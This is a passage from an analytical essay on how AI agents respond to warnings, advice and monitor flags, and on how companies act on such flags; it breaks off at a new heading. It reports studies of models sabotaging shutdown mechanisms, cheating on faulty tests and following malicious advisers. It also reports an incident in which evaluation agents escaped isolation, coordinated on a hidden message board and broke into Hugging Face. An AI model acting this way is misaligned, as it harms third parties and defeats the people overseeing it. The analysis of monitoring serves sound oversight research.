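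A claim of authorization can also change the response. In a smaller experiment, Munirathinam told some agents that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials without this claim but in only one of five with it. GPT-4o mini still withdrew every time, and so did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its two trials. Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative than the claim in its instructions. Whether an agent was right to continue depends on whether the owner had really authorized the check. These trials can show that a response is possible, but they are too few to show how common it is. GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials without the claim, but in only 15 of 20 in the larger test.

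A milder notice advised caution, and agents were supposed to mention it to their operators and continue. They continued, but none mentioned the notice in 100 trials. Mentioning it would have taken one sentence, so even a small chance that the operator needed to know would have justified it.

Munirathinam later tested the mid-task halt on a simulated task with six models, some of them newer. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in a combined 8 of 100. Software that ended the run as soon as a halt arrived stopped the agents in all 120 trials by design, but an enforced halt is binding and therefore not a warning.

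Finishing the task seems to be a strong motive in other settings too. Munirathinam describes a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models mid-task that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

### Recognizing a danger and acting anyway

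An agent may also fail to act on a danger it can recognize without help. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 episodes in which agents had done something risky in a simulated environment. One agent, for example, had freed disk space by deleting files without checking whether they mattered. Tang and colleagues gave models a short description of each episode and asked whether the action was risky, then asked the same question about the full record. Finally, they put the models in the agent's place, just before the risky action.

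The models recognized over 98% of the risks from the short descriptions and 60% to 88% from the full records, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between recognizing risks and acting safely is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every episode in the two recognition tests was risky, so a model could have passed both by calling everything risky. An action counted as safe only if another language model gave it the highest of four safety scores. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are better evidence that the gap can exist than of how large it is now.

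Tang and colleagues then had a second copy of the same model criticize each proposed action, using a short description of the situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe actions rose from 18% to 80%, compared with 55% when the researchers only added safety guidance to its instructions. Llama 3.1 70B's share rose from 5% to 45%, compared with 17% with the guidance alone. As a critic, the same model could therefore spot risks that it had taken as an agent. Unlike someone giving a non-binding warning, however, the critic could reject an action and make the agent try again until the critic found no risk or the agent ran out of attempts.

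### Helpful and malicious advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested whether six recent models could tell which advice to follow, using three kinds of task. In four tasks, the agent had to find a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which spread viruses. In ten, it had to pick the best of four online listings, one of them a scam. In another ten, it had to choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

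Another model, GPT-5, acted as an external adviser. It had the right answer and gave advice meant to steer the agent either towards it or away from it. The agents solved 71% of the tasks on average without advice, 91% with the helpful adviser and 31% with the malicious one. Being good at a task gave little protection against malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved three quarters of the website tasks without advice and none with the malicious adviser, but there were only four such tasks, so each one has a large effect on the result.

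Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate how much the advised action would help, from −1 to 1. The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the agents could usually tell the two apart. But answering this question may have led them to evaluate advice that they would otherwise have followed without much thought, so the ratings don't show whether they normally judged advice before acting on it.

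One remedy was a reminder that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative. The other, which Robinson and colleagues call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries. One identifies the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action with the adviser's arguments withheld, and a third asks what the agent would do without advice. The harness also keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and changes after each rating. When the recommendation differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the recommendation only if the trust score exceeds the agent's usual success rate when working alone.

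After one rating *v*, trust becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 if *v* is positive and 0.5 − *v*²/4 if it is negative. In a task with a single decision, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would therefore follow contrary advice only if it rated the advised action above about 0.89, a high threshold that is reflected in the results.

| Safeguard | Solved with malicious adviser | Solved with helpful adviser |
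|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Reminder | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness prevented most of the harm from bad advice but also lost most of the benefit from good advice. An agent that ignored the adviser would solve 71% in both columns. On these averages, the harness is the best of the three options only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful, and even then it gains less than one percentage point. Below that range, ignoring the adviser does better, and above it, an agent with no safeguard does better.

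Robinson and colleagues got much better results in the shopping and code tasks when they lowered the required trust to 0.5. Agents then solved 97% of these tasks with the helpful adviser and 57% with the malicious one, compared with 67% unaided. At this setting, using the harness beats ignoring the adviser as long as more than about a quarter of advisers are helpful. On the websites, however, agents with the same setting solved only 33% of tasks even with the helpful adviser. The models rated the correct links there barely above zero on average, so the harness had little basis for trusting good advice. The harness's value therefore depends on both how cautious its designer makes it and how well the agent can judge a recommendation.

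Robinson and colleagues link their experiment to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code, although the other agent had no authority to approve it.

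### Peers and auditors

Other agents can also set an example. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), 1,260 agents worked in teams of three, each with its own programming task. One of the five tests for each program contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. For example, a program that correctly identified leap years would fail a test that wrongly counted 1900 as one. A scripted fourth teammate said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or said nothing.

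With a silent teammate, 63% of agents cheated. The share was 66% when the teammate admitted cheating and 56% when it described the honest solution. The seven models differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% with one that admitted cheating and 45% with one that described the honest solution. The two Claude models never cheated, although they read the teammate's message in more than 90% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message.

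Timing explains part of this. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the false answer into its program before the teammate spoke. In a pilot, agents running on this model and the two Claude models got notice of the message only after they had decided to submit their work, and none of the 36 read it. When Ozer and colleagues delivered the notice slightly earlier, most of the Claude agents read the message. A warning may have to reach an agent before its next decision to have any effect, even if the danger is still some way off.

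Ozer and colleagues also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat. The agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks there, but 6.3% of those told about the auditor did so, compared with 3.2% of the others. The researchers had expected the auditor to discourage such posts. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for most of the posts in both conditions. The published rates imply that among the other six models, 16 of 540 agents posted about their tasks when told about the auditor and one of 540 did when not told.

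Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and several addressed the team leader. The agents may therefore have treated the chat as a place to report problems to the auditor. The message backfired if the rule was meant to keep agents from discussing their work, but it was useful if the auditor wanted to hear about faulty tests. Cheating was slightly less common in teams that knew of the auditor, but Ozer and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Telling agents about the auditor did not reliably make them more likely to report a teammate's cheating, which 31% did with an auditor and 29% without.

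These experiments varied the content of messages more than the identity of the sender. Researchers could test whether agents give more weight to people, other models or their own earlier answers by attributing identical advice to each source and measuring how far the agents move towards it, as psychologists do with human participants.

### Does cheap-talk theory apply to a trained agent?

In cheap-talk theory, the recipient takes the sender's interests into account. An AI agent's response to advice comes largely from training, and the agent may not consider those interests at all. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which language models were good at accounting for other people's motives in controlled settings but less good in realistic ones, such as online advertisements.

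Theory predicts that a malicious adviser whose motives are known will have no influence, since the recipient can ignore it. If the agents in *Under the Influence* had ignored their malicious adviser, they would have solved 71% of the tasks instead of 31%, but they did not know it was malicious. Judging by the averages, an agent that trusts advice as freely as these did will do better than one that ignores it if more than about two thirds of advisers are helpful. Most people who give a language model suggestions probably do want it to succeed, so training could reasonably produce a trusting agent.

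Robinson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback makes models naively trusting because it rewards them for satisfying users. The ratings are evidence against defending this trust as reasonable given how reliable advisers are on average, because the agents could see that this particular advice was bad. A recipient who made full use of that information would have followed less of the advice.

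The theory may be more useful for predicting how warners will behave towards such an agent. A trained agent tends to respond to warnings in the same way until its developer changes it, and a warner can learn that response by trial and error. The agent then resembles a principal who has committed to a rule in advance. If the rule is to obey every warning, anyone who gains from stopping the agent has a reason to send false ones. A human principal might start to ignore a warner after several false alarms, but an agent that begins each task with no memory of earlier ones will not, unless someone gives it the warner's record.

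### Why following every warning would be a defect

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how often agents stop legitimate work because of a false warning. The warnings appeared in text that outsiders could have written, and nothing in the official records supported them. Xiao ran three models on 51 tasks, with their normal instructions and with an added instruction to put caution first.

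| Model | Wrongly stopped, normal instructions | Wrongly stopped, caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 86% |

When there was no false warning, Gemini completed 96% of the same tasks under either set of instructions, so a developer who tested the cautious version only on ordinary tasks would have seen no drop in its completion rate. Some of GPT-5.4's failures may have had causes other than the false warning, since the caution instruction also made it less successful on tasks without a warning.

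The wording of a warning may sometimes affect an AI agent's decision more than the danger does. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal restriction either as a warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek stopped every time when given the warning and never when given only the facts, although it should have stopped in both cases. The other two models showed smaller differences that could have been due to chance, and the pattern did not hold consistently in a second set of tasks.

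Xiao also told agents to check warnings against official records or the underlying content before stopping, and labelled how trustworthy each source was. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, DeepSeek completed 100%, up from 27% under the caution instruction. GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 73% and Gemini from 13% to 100%. Real systems may not have such reliable labels.

The cost-loss rule shows what a check is worth. Suppose an agent receives 100 warnings, of which 20 are true. Stopping loses one unit of work, ignoring a true warning causes a loss of ten units, and a check that always finds the truth uses 0.05 units. Without a check, the agent should stop for every warning, because 20% of them are true and its action threshold is 10%. Now suppose outsiders notice that it always stops and add 300 false warnings.

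| Policy | Cost with 100 warnings | Cost with 400 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 100 | 400 |
| Never stop | 200 | 200 |
| Check, and stop if the warning is true | 25 | 40 |

With the extra warnings, only 5% of the warnings are true, and an agent that can't check them should ignore them all, including the 20 true ones. An agent that can check them still acts on every true warning, with little extra effort. However, the check is reliable only if the records it uses are accurate. When Xiao changed the official records to match the false warnings, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of cases. Stopping was the right response to those records, so anyone who can alter them can still stop the agent.

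## When principals act on an AI monitor's flags

AI companies use AI monitors to watch other AI systems and the people who use them. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads records of what agents or users have done and flags cases that look dangerous. A flag is a non-binding warning about one case, and the company's staff decide what, if anything, to do about it.

A flag goes through several stages before it changes anything. The monitor raises it, a member of staff sees it, and someone investigates. The investigator has to believe the danger is real and, if she can't act on it herself, escalate the case to someone who can. Uptake occurs only when one of them acts. Small losses at each stage compound. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs, and 80% of true flags survive each of the five later stages, the company acts on only 29% of harmful runs.

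An investigator who finds an innocent explanation for a flag should close the case, so a flag that leads to no further action may have been handled correctly. To know how well it handles flags, a company therefore needs to record the stage at which it stopped pursuing each one and why.

### More flags than people can check

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so it raises about 9 true flags and 500 false ones a day. If staff have time to check only 100 of these 509 flags, chosen at random, they catch an average of 1.8 of the 10 harmful runs (18%), and on about one day in seven they catch none.

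Leaving a flag unchecked can be reasonable, because only 1.8% of the flags are true. A check is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.8% of the loss that catching a harmful run would prevent. If a check takes 15 minutes and costs £20, that loss must be more than about £1,130. If it is, the company should hire more people, since checking all 509 flags would take about 127 hours of work a day.

Staff can also find more true flags by starting with the most serious. If the monitor ranks flags by severity and the top 100 include seven of the nine true ones, staff will find those seven with the same 100 checks. A good ranking reflects both how likely a flag is to be true and how much harm it concerns. A flag with a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 should rank above one with a 50% chance of a loss of 4, because its expected loss is 10 rather than 2.

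Another option is to have a second, more expensive model screen the flags. If it forwards 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones to staff, they receive about 33 a day and can check them all. The table compares these changes.

| Change | Flags reaching staff each day | True flags found each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 1.8 |
| Monitor catches every harmful run | 510 | 2.0 |
| Monitor's false-alarm rate halves | 259 | 3.5 |
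| Staff check 200 flags instead of 100 | 509 | 3.5 |
| Staff check the 100 most severe flags | 509 | 7.0 |
| A second model screens the flags | 33 | 8.1 |

A perfect hit rate hardly helps when staff can check only a fifth of the flags. The last two rows depend on favourable assumptions. For example, a second model would remove few of the false flags if it made the same mistakes as the first.

Ranking also means that staff never check a kind of harm that always looks mild, whereas random checks give every true flag about a one-in-five chance of being checked. Staff could instead check the top 80 flags and a random 20 of the rest. If the top 80 include six true flags, the random checks will find another about once a week. The company catches almost one fewer harmful run a day than with ranking alone, but it learns which harms are ranked too low.

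*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that combines screening with random checks. According to the technology news site Diario TI, it starts with lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms, and also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. Next, an AI investigator reconstructs the case from the agent's full history. For sensitive work, another automated step compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

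An earlier OpenAI system produced far fewer flags than the example above. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that the system analysed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in the five months to March 2026. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. A small team could check that many alerts, about seven a day. But the low count could mean that serious problems were rare or that the system missed them.

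### Did acting on the flag help?

To find out whether acting on flags prevents harm, a company might compare the flags its staff acted on with those they dismissed. Hospitals can make a similar comparison with software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software monitors patients' vital signs and test results and alerts a doctor or nurse, who may dismiss the alert. As with drug alerts, the share that clinicians dismiss doesn't show whether they were wrong to do so, and death rates can also be misleading.

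Suppose the software at a hospital correctly flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half are clear cases, and 10% of them die. The other half are complicated cases, and 30% of them die. Clinicians promptly answer 80% of the alerts about clear cases but only 40% of those about complicated ones, and answering promptly makes no difference to survival.

| | Answered promptly | Deaths | Not answered promptly | Deaths |
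|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Complicated cases | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 |
| All | 600 | 100 (17%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

Prompt answers appear to save eight patients in every 100, although they save nobody. If clinicians instead hurried to the complicated cases, with the two response rates reversed, 23% of patients with a prompt answer would die, compared with 15% of the others, and prompt answers would appear to increase deaths. Researchers can adjust for differences that the hospital records, such as blood pressure, but not for what a nurse noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

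A hospital could better measure whether alerts save lives by showing them on half its wards, chosen at random, while the software records them silently on the rest. Suppose 18% of flagged patients die on wards where clinicians see the alerts and 20% die on wards where they don't, and the difference is too large to be chance. Showing the alerts then saves two of every 100 flagged patients. If clinicians respond promptly to 60% of alerts, and the other alerts make no difference, prompt responses save about 3.3 (2/0.6) of every 100 patients who receive them.

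An AI company can't safely ignore flags at random when an agent may be attacking someone, but it can plant simulated attacks among its real traffic and record how far staff escalate each flag. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and recorded incidents. Such a test measures the human response only if the staff who receive the flags don't know it is a test.

### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

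People at OpenAI saw several signs of trouble before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, 2026. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report that August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | None |
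| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert after a shared service failed led responders to signs of an administrator-level compromise | Responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders stopped the evaluations and on July 20 found evidence linking them to Hugging Face |

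On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On June 27, responders saw the alert, investigated it, and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* nevertheless describes the company as having missed or failed to act on the warning signs. The decision to let the run continue is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't explained it. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report doesn't include any employees' reasoning.

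The responders may have had a reasonable explanation for the alert. The agents' task in this evaluation was to find and exploit security weaknesses, so they could be expected to set off security tools even when nothing was wrong. But the responders also learned that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network, in an evaluation that OpenAI meant to isolate. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator access on June 26. The responders didn't know this, so it can't count against their decision, although they might have discovered it if they had investigated longer.

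The company as a whole also knew more than any one team. Suppose a responder starts with a 1% chance that agents are causing serious trouble outside their test, and each warning sign is five times as likely if they are. One sign raises the chance to about 5%, and two independent signs raise it to about 20%. If the company's threshold for stopping is 10%, it should continue after either sign alone but stop after both. If nobody told the June responders what the internal team had seen in May, they may have weighed one sign instead of two.

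The internal team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still not aware that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the breach, which came from evaluations after July 7. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to keep similar evaluations paused until it understood what the agents were doing. The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. Agents were back on the public internet by July 8. Responders had acted on the July 5 alert, but they had treated the problem mainly as a software weakness. Even without hindsight, they could have asked whether agents that had found one weakness would look for another.

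Pressure to move quickly may have made staff reluctant to stop. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus thinks OpenAI should replace its management. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees and on messages it had seen. The employees' warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't explain the June 27 decision, but staff who know that executives want speed may hesitate to stop a run.

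OpenAI wrote in August that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October it reported replaying the recorded activity through its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. Both claims are OpenAI's own judgements in hindsight. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not running during the July evaluations.

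OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so success on this recording is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour. The replay also ends with the alert, so it doesn't test whether responders would act on it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents. But its responders also had time on June 27 and let the run continue.

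In September, OpenAI did act on a flag. A model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The faster flag may have helped, but after July the staff also had good reason to take such an event seriously from the start.

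### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". On February 10, 2026, the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

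About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the flag, and some urged senior management to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The ban was a partial response to the flag, since it cut off the user's access to that account but did not address the danger to others outside ChatGPT.

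Judging the decision fairly requires knowing what the reviewers had read by June 2025. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes conversations about guns from the months before the attack, but gives no dates that would show whether the reviewers could have seen them. OpenAI fought in court to keep the records sealed. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered their release with limited redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The British Columbia government is suing OpenAI and alleges that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (quoted in Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Whether it could have depends on what the police would have done after the call.

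The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent. But the cost-loss rule depends on how likely the harm is, and a distant harm can be just as likely as an imminent one. Imminence matters mainly because a company with more time can wait for better evidence. Waiting makes sense only if the company can keep monitoring the user, and after the ban OpenAI had no new activity to monitor on that account. The user also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

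A referral to the police would also have been a non-binding warning, with the police as principal. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the police had previously dealt with the user over her mental health. The police could have considered the conversations alongside that history, which OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about.

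A company's threshold for referring an account to the police can be much lower than the police's threshold for visiting the account holder, because the police can check their own records first. Suppose a company refers 500 accounts a year, and six belong to people who would go on to attack someone, a precision of 1.2%. The police find further cause for concern in their records about four of those six people and 25 of the other 494. Of these 29 people, about 14% would go on to attack someone. A visit that would be unjustified at 1.2% might be justified at 14%.

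In this example, referrals also give the police the private conversations of 494 people who would never have attacked anyone. Some may have been writing fiction, and others may have been in distress and may stop seeking help if they fear a police visit. A threshold that would have caught this user could therefore still be too low if it would expose too many harmless people.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. She didn't estimate how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer, so we can't tell from her statement whether the new threshold is better overall.

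In her letter, written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary says OpenAI worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago". A company that loosens its criteria can recheck accounts it has already banned, but she mentions no such review. OpenAI also had little outside guidance. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that Parliament has set no clear rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger.

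### What a responder needs

On June 27 and at Tumbler Ridge, people investigated a flag and then decided against the strongest response. Such decisions may be right when the only alternative is drastic, but a cheaper response can change the answer. Suppose a flag has a 2% chance of being true, the harm would cost 1,000 units and ending the run would cost 50. The threshold for ending the run is 5%, so nobody should end it on that flag alone. But if a half-hour pause costs one unit and is long enough to find the truth, the average gain from pausing is

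0.02 × (1,000 − 50) − 1 = 18 units.

Pausing is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. A team that can only end a run or let it continue will rightly dismiss many flags that would justify a pause. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious danger within 30 minutes.

A short pause is useful only if the flag comes with evidence that someone can check in that time. An investigator can learn little from a score alone, but the agent's transcript and matching network records let her see what it tried to do and whether it succeeded. As OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. When a model leaves out its intention, the flag may come with much weaker evidence.

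A monitor's precision affects how carefully people investigate its flags. A team that has seen 50 false flags for every true one has reason to expect an innocent explanation, and it may stop at the first one it finds. General security alerts are especially likely to be false during a test of hacking ability, because the test itself can set them off. A separate alert for activity outside the assigned target would be more precise, and the team could not dismiss it as part of the test.

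The responder also needs clear authority to act. Otherwise, like a warner who fears blame, she may wait too long. The company can prevent this by telling her in advance that she may pause a run and won't be penalized for a false alarm. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause activity after signs of misaligned behaviour and who must approve restarting it. The important decision on July 7 was whether to restart.

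Some flags fit no existing category. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always match traditional kinds of safety or security incident. On July 5, responders opened a security incident, for which the usual response is to repair the system and resume work. At Tumbler Ridge, the rules provided for a ban if the user had broken OpenAI's policy and a referral if violence was imminent, but didn't clearly cover a serious danger whose timing was unknown. In such cases, responders can close the case by following the rules, but have to argue for an exception if they want to do more. A company could reduce this imbalance by naming someone to handle every serious flag that fits no category, with the power to order a pause.

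## Between advice and command: delegation, partial commitment and duties to respond

The power to order a pause is of little use to someone who has no time to find out whether one is needed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule an adviser. But if the adviser knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

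### Who really decides

Suppose a harbour master and her deputy each look for a plan for the coming storm. Her best plan is worth 100 to her, the deputy's favourite plan is worth 80 to her on average, and carrying on as usual is worth 0. She works out her best plan with probability *E*, and he works out his favourite with probability *e*. She uses her own plan when she has one and otherwise approves his, so before counting the time she spends, she averages

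100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)*e*.

If *E* is 60% and *e* is 50%, she averages 76, and the deputy effectively decides what happens in 20% of storms. If other work reduces *E* to 10%, her average falls to 46 and he decides in 45% of storms, although her formal powers haven't changed.

Her workload also affects how hard the deputy tries. His plan matters only when she has none of her own, which is now 90% of the time instead of 40%. If he responds by raising *e* to 80%, her average recovers to about 68. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole argue that well-designed organizations in a sense always overload their managers. A principal who investigates every danger herself gives her warners less reason to investigate carefully.

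She could also give the deputy the formal right to decide. He would then get his favourite plan whenever he had found it, even if she had found a better one. With *E* at 60% and *e* at 50%, this would lower her average from 76 to 70, so it benefits her only if the extra authority motivates him to raise *e* above 80%. He may also tell her more once she can't overrule him. When their aims are far apart, a deputy without formal authority may hide what he knows for fear she will use it against his plan.

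Urgency shifts control to the adviser, as overload does. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. Similarly, a responder who first learns about an experiment from a 3 a.m. alert may have to accept the explanation of the people running it.

### Letting the adviser decide

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks when a principal should hand the decision to a better-informed adviser instead of listening to his advice. In the earlier example, the warner wants slightly higher precautions than the harbour master does, with a bias *b* of 1/20. If the warner sets the precautions, they are always 0.05 higher than the harbour master wants, and her average loss is *b*², or 0.0025, compared with about 0.016 under cheap talk and about 0.083 with no advice.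 Delegation adds a small constant error, but it lets the port use everything the warner knows about how severe each storm is. In this example, delegation beats cheap talk at any bias small enough for cheap talk to convey any information.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The veto brings back the exaggeration that full delegation removes. Suppose the harbour master can reject the warner's proposal and fall back on precautions of 0.50. For a storm of 0.54, the warner would like 0.59. If it proposes that, she can work out the severity and will veto, because 0.50 is closer to what she wants. The warner can avoid the veto by proposing 0.61, which she would take as a sign of a storm of 0.56.

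Dessein's result is a poor guide to many warnings because it depends on a small, known bias. If the warner's bias turned out to be 0.3, delegation would give the harbour master a loss of 0.09, more than having no advice at all. The example also leaves out catastrophes, since its worst mistake, such as taking no precautions against the most severe storm, causes a loss of 1. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 the warner makes a mistake that the harbour master would have caught. Delegation is still much better than cheap talk if that mistake causes a loss of 1, but it is worse if the loss is more than about 13. An AI monitor with full control over dangerous experiments could easily make mistakes thousands of times as harmful as an ordinary day's misjudgement.

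When a port can only open or close, delegation may change nothing. The port with the 0.55 threshold already closes whenever the alarmist warns, so giving the alarmist formal authority would not change the port's decisions. Likewise, in Deimen and Szalay's model of two company divisions, one division takes the other's advice at face value, and the informed division gets its way whoever has the right to decide. But the port with the 0.7 threshold ignores the alarmist, and handing the alarmist control would raise the port's average loss from 0.50 to 0.58.

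A principal can also share control by delegating one of two related decisions. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that this improves communication when the activities are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more valuable. The improvement can be large enough to make up for the loss of control. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and never benefits the principal.

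### A rule that binds only some of the time

Delegation gives the decision to the warner. A principal can instead keep the decision and commit to a rule for responding to messages. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows that she may be able to guarantee herself a higher payoff if the rule binds her only with some probability.

Suppose an inspector always wants the port to spend more on a crane, whether or not it is dangerous. He can't convey any information through ordinary cheap talk. Now suppose a fixed rule determines spending in half the cases and the harbour master decides the rest. When the inspector reports, he doesn't know which will apply to the crane he is reporting on. Under the rule, the port spends 1 on a crane he reports as dangerous and 0 on one he reports as sound. The harbour master spends more the more likely she thinks the crane is to be dangerous, from 0 if she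 is certain it is sound to 1 if she is certain it is dangerous.

Since the inspector only wants more spending, he will use both reports only if they bring the same amount on average. Under the rule, spending is 1 higher after "dangerous" than after "sound", so the harbour master must spend 1 less after "dangerous" than after "sound". She will do that only if she is certain that each report means its opposite. So in the only equilibrium in which he uses both reports, the inspector always says the opposite of the truth, and the harbour master always learns the truth.

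Getting the information this way leads to large losses, because the rule gets every case it decides wrong. If half the cranes are dangerous and losses equal the squared gap between spending and need, the port loses an average of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it ignored the inspector and always spent 0.5. The rule does less harm if it decides nearly all the cases. If it decides 95% of them, the difference between its spending after one report and after the other only has to be 1/19, or about 0.05, to balance the harbour master's response.

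The port still needs a way to benefit from what it learns without giving the inspector a reason to lie. Iakovlev's example is an auditor who wants to give high scores only to banks with high standards. Every bank wants a high score but dislikes risk. If a bank values each score at its square root, a one-in-three chance of a score of 1, with 0 otherwise, is worth the same to it as a certain score of 1/9. The auditor can therefore give the gamble to banks that claim high standards and the certain score to the others. No bank gains by lying, and if the banks tell the truth, those with high standards get higher scores on average.

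But if the rule always binds, the banks have no reason to tell the truth either. They might answer at random, and the auditor would do no better than if it had never asked. A small chance that a human will interpret the answer can prevent this, as in the crane example. In another of Iakovlev's examples, an insurer gets a payoff of about 0.21 without information from its applicants and can guarantee itself about 0.23 with a partly binding rule. A fully binding rule could yield about 0.27 if the applicants cooperated, but it guarantees no more than 0.21.

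These guarantees don't cover the case where the agent always sends the same message, which none of Iakovlev's mechanisms can prevent. They also concern an agent whose preferences don't depend on the truth, unlike a weather office that doesn't want ports to close in good weather. Still, the model suggests a reason to keep some human review in a mostly automated system, even if the humans are no more accurate than the software.

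### When the AI chooses whether to ask

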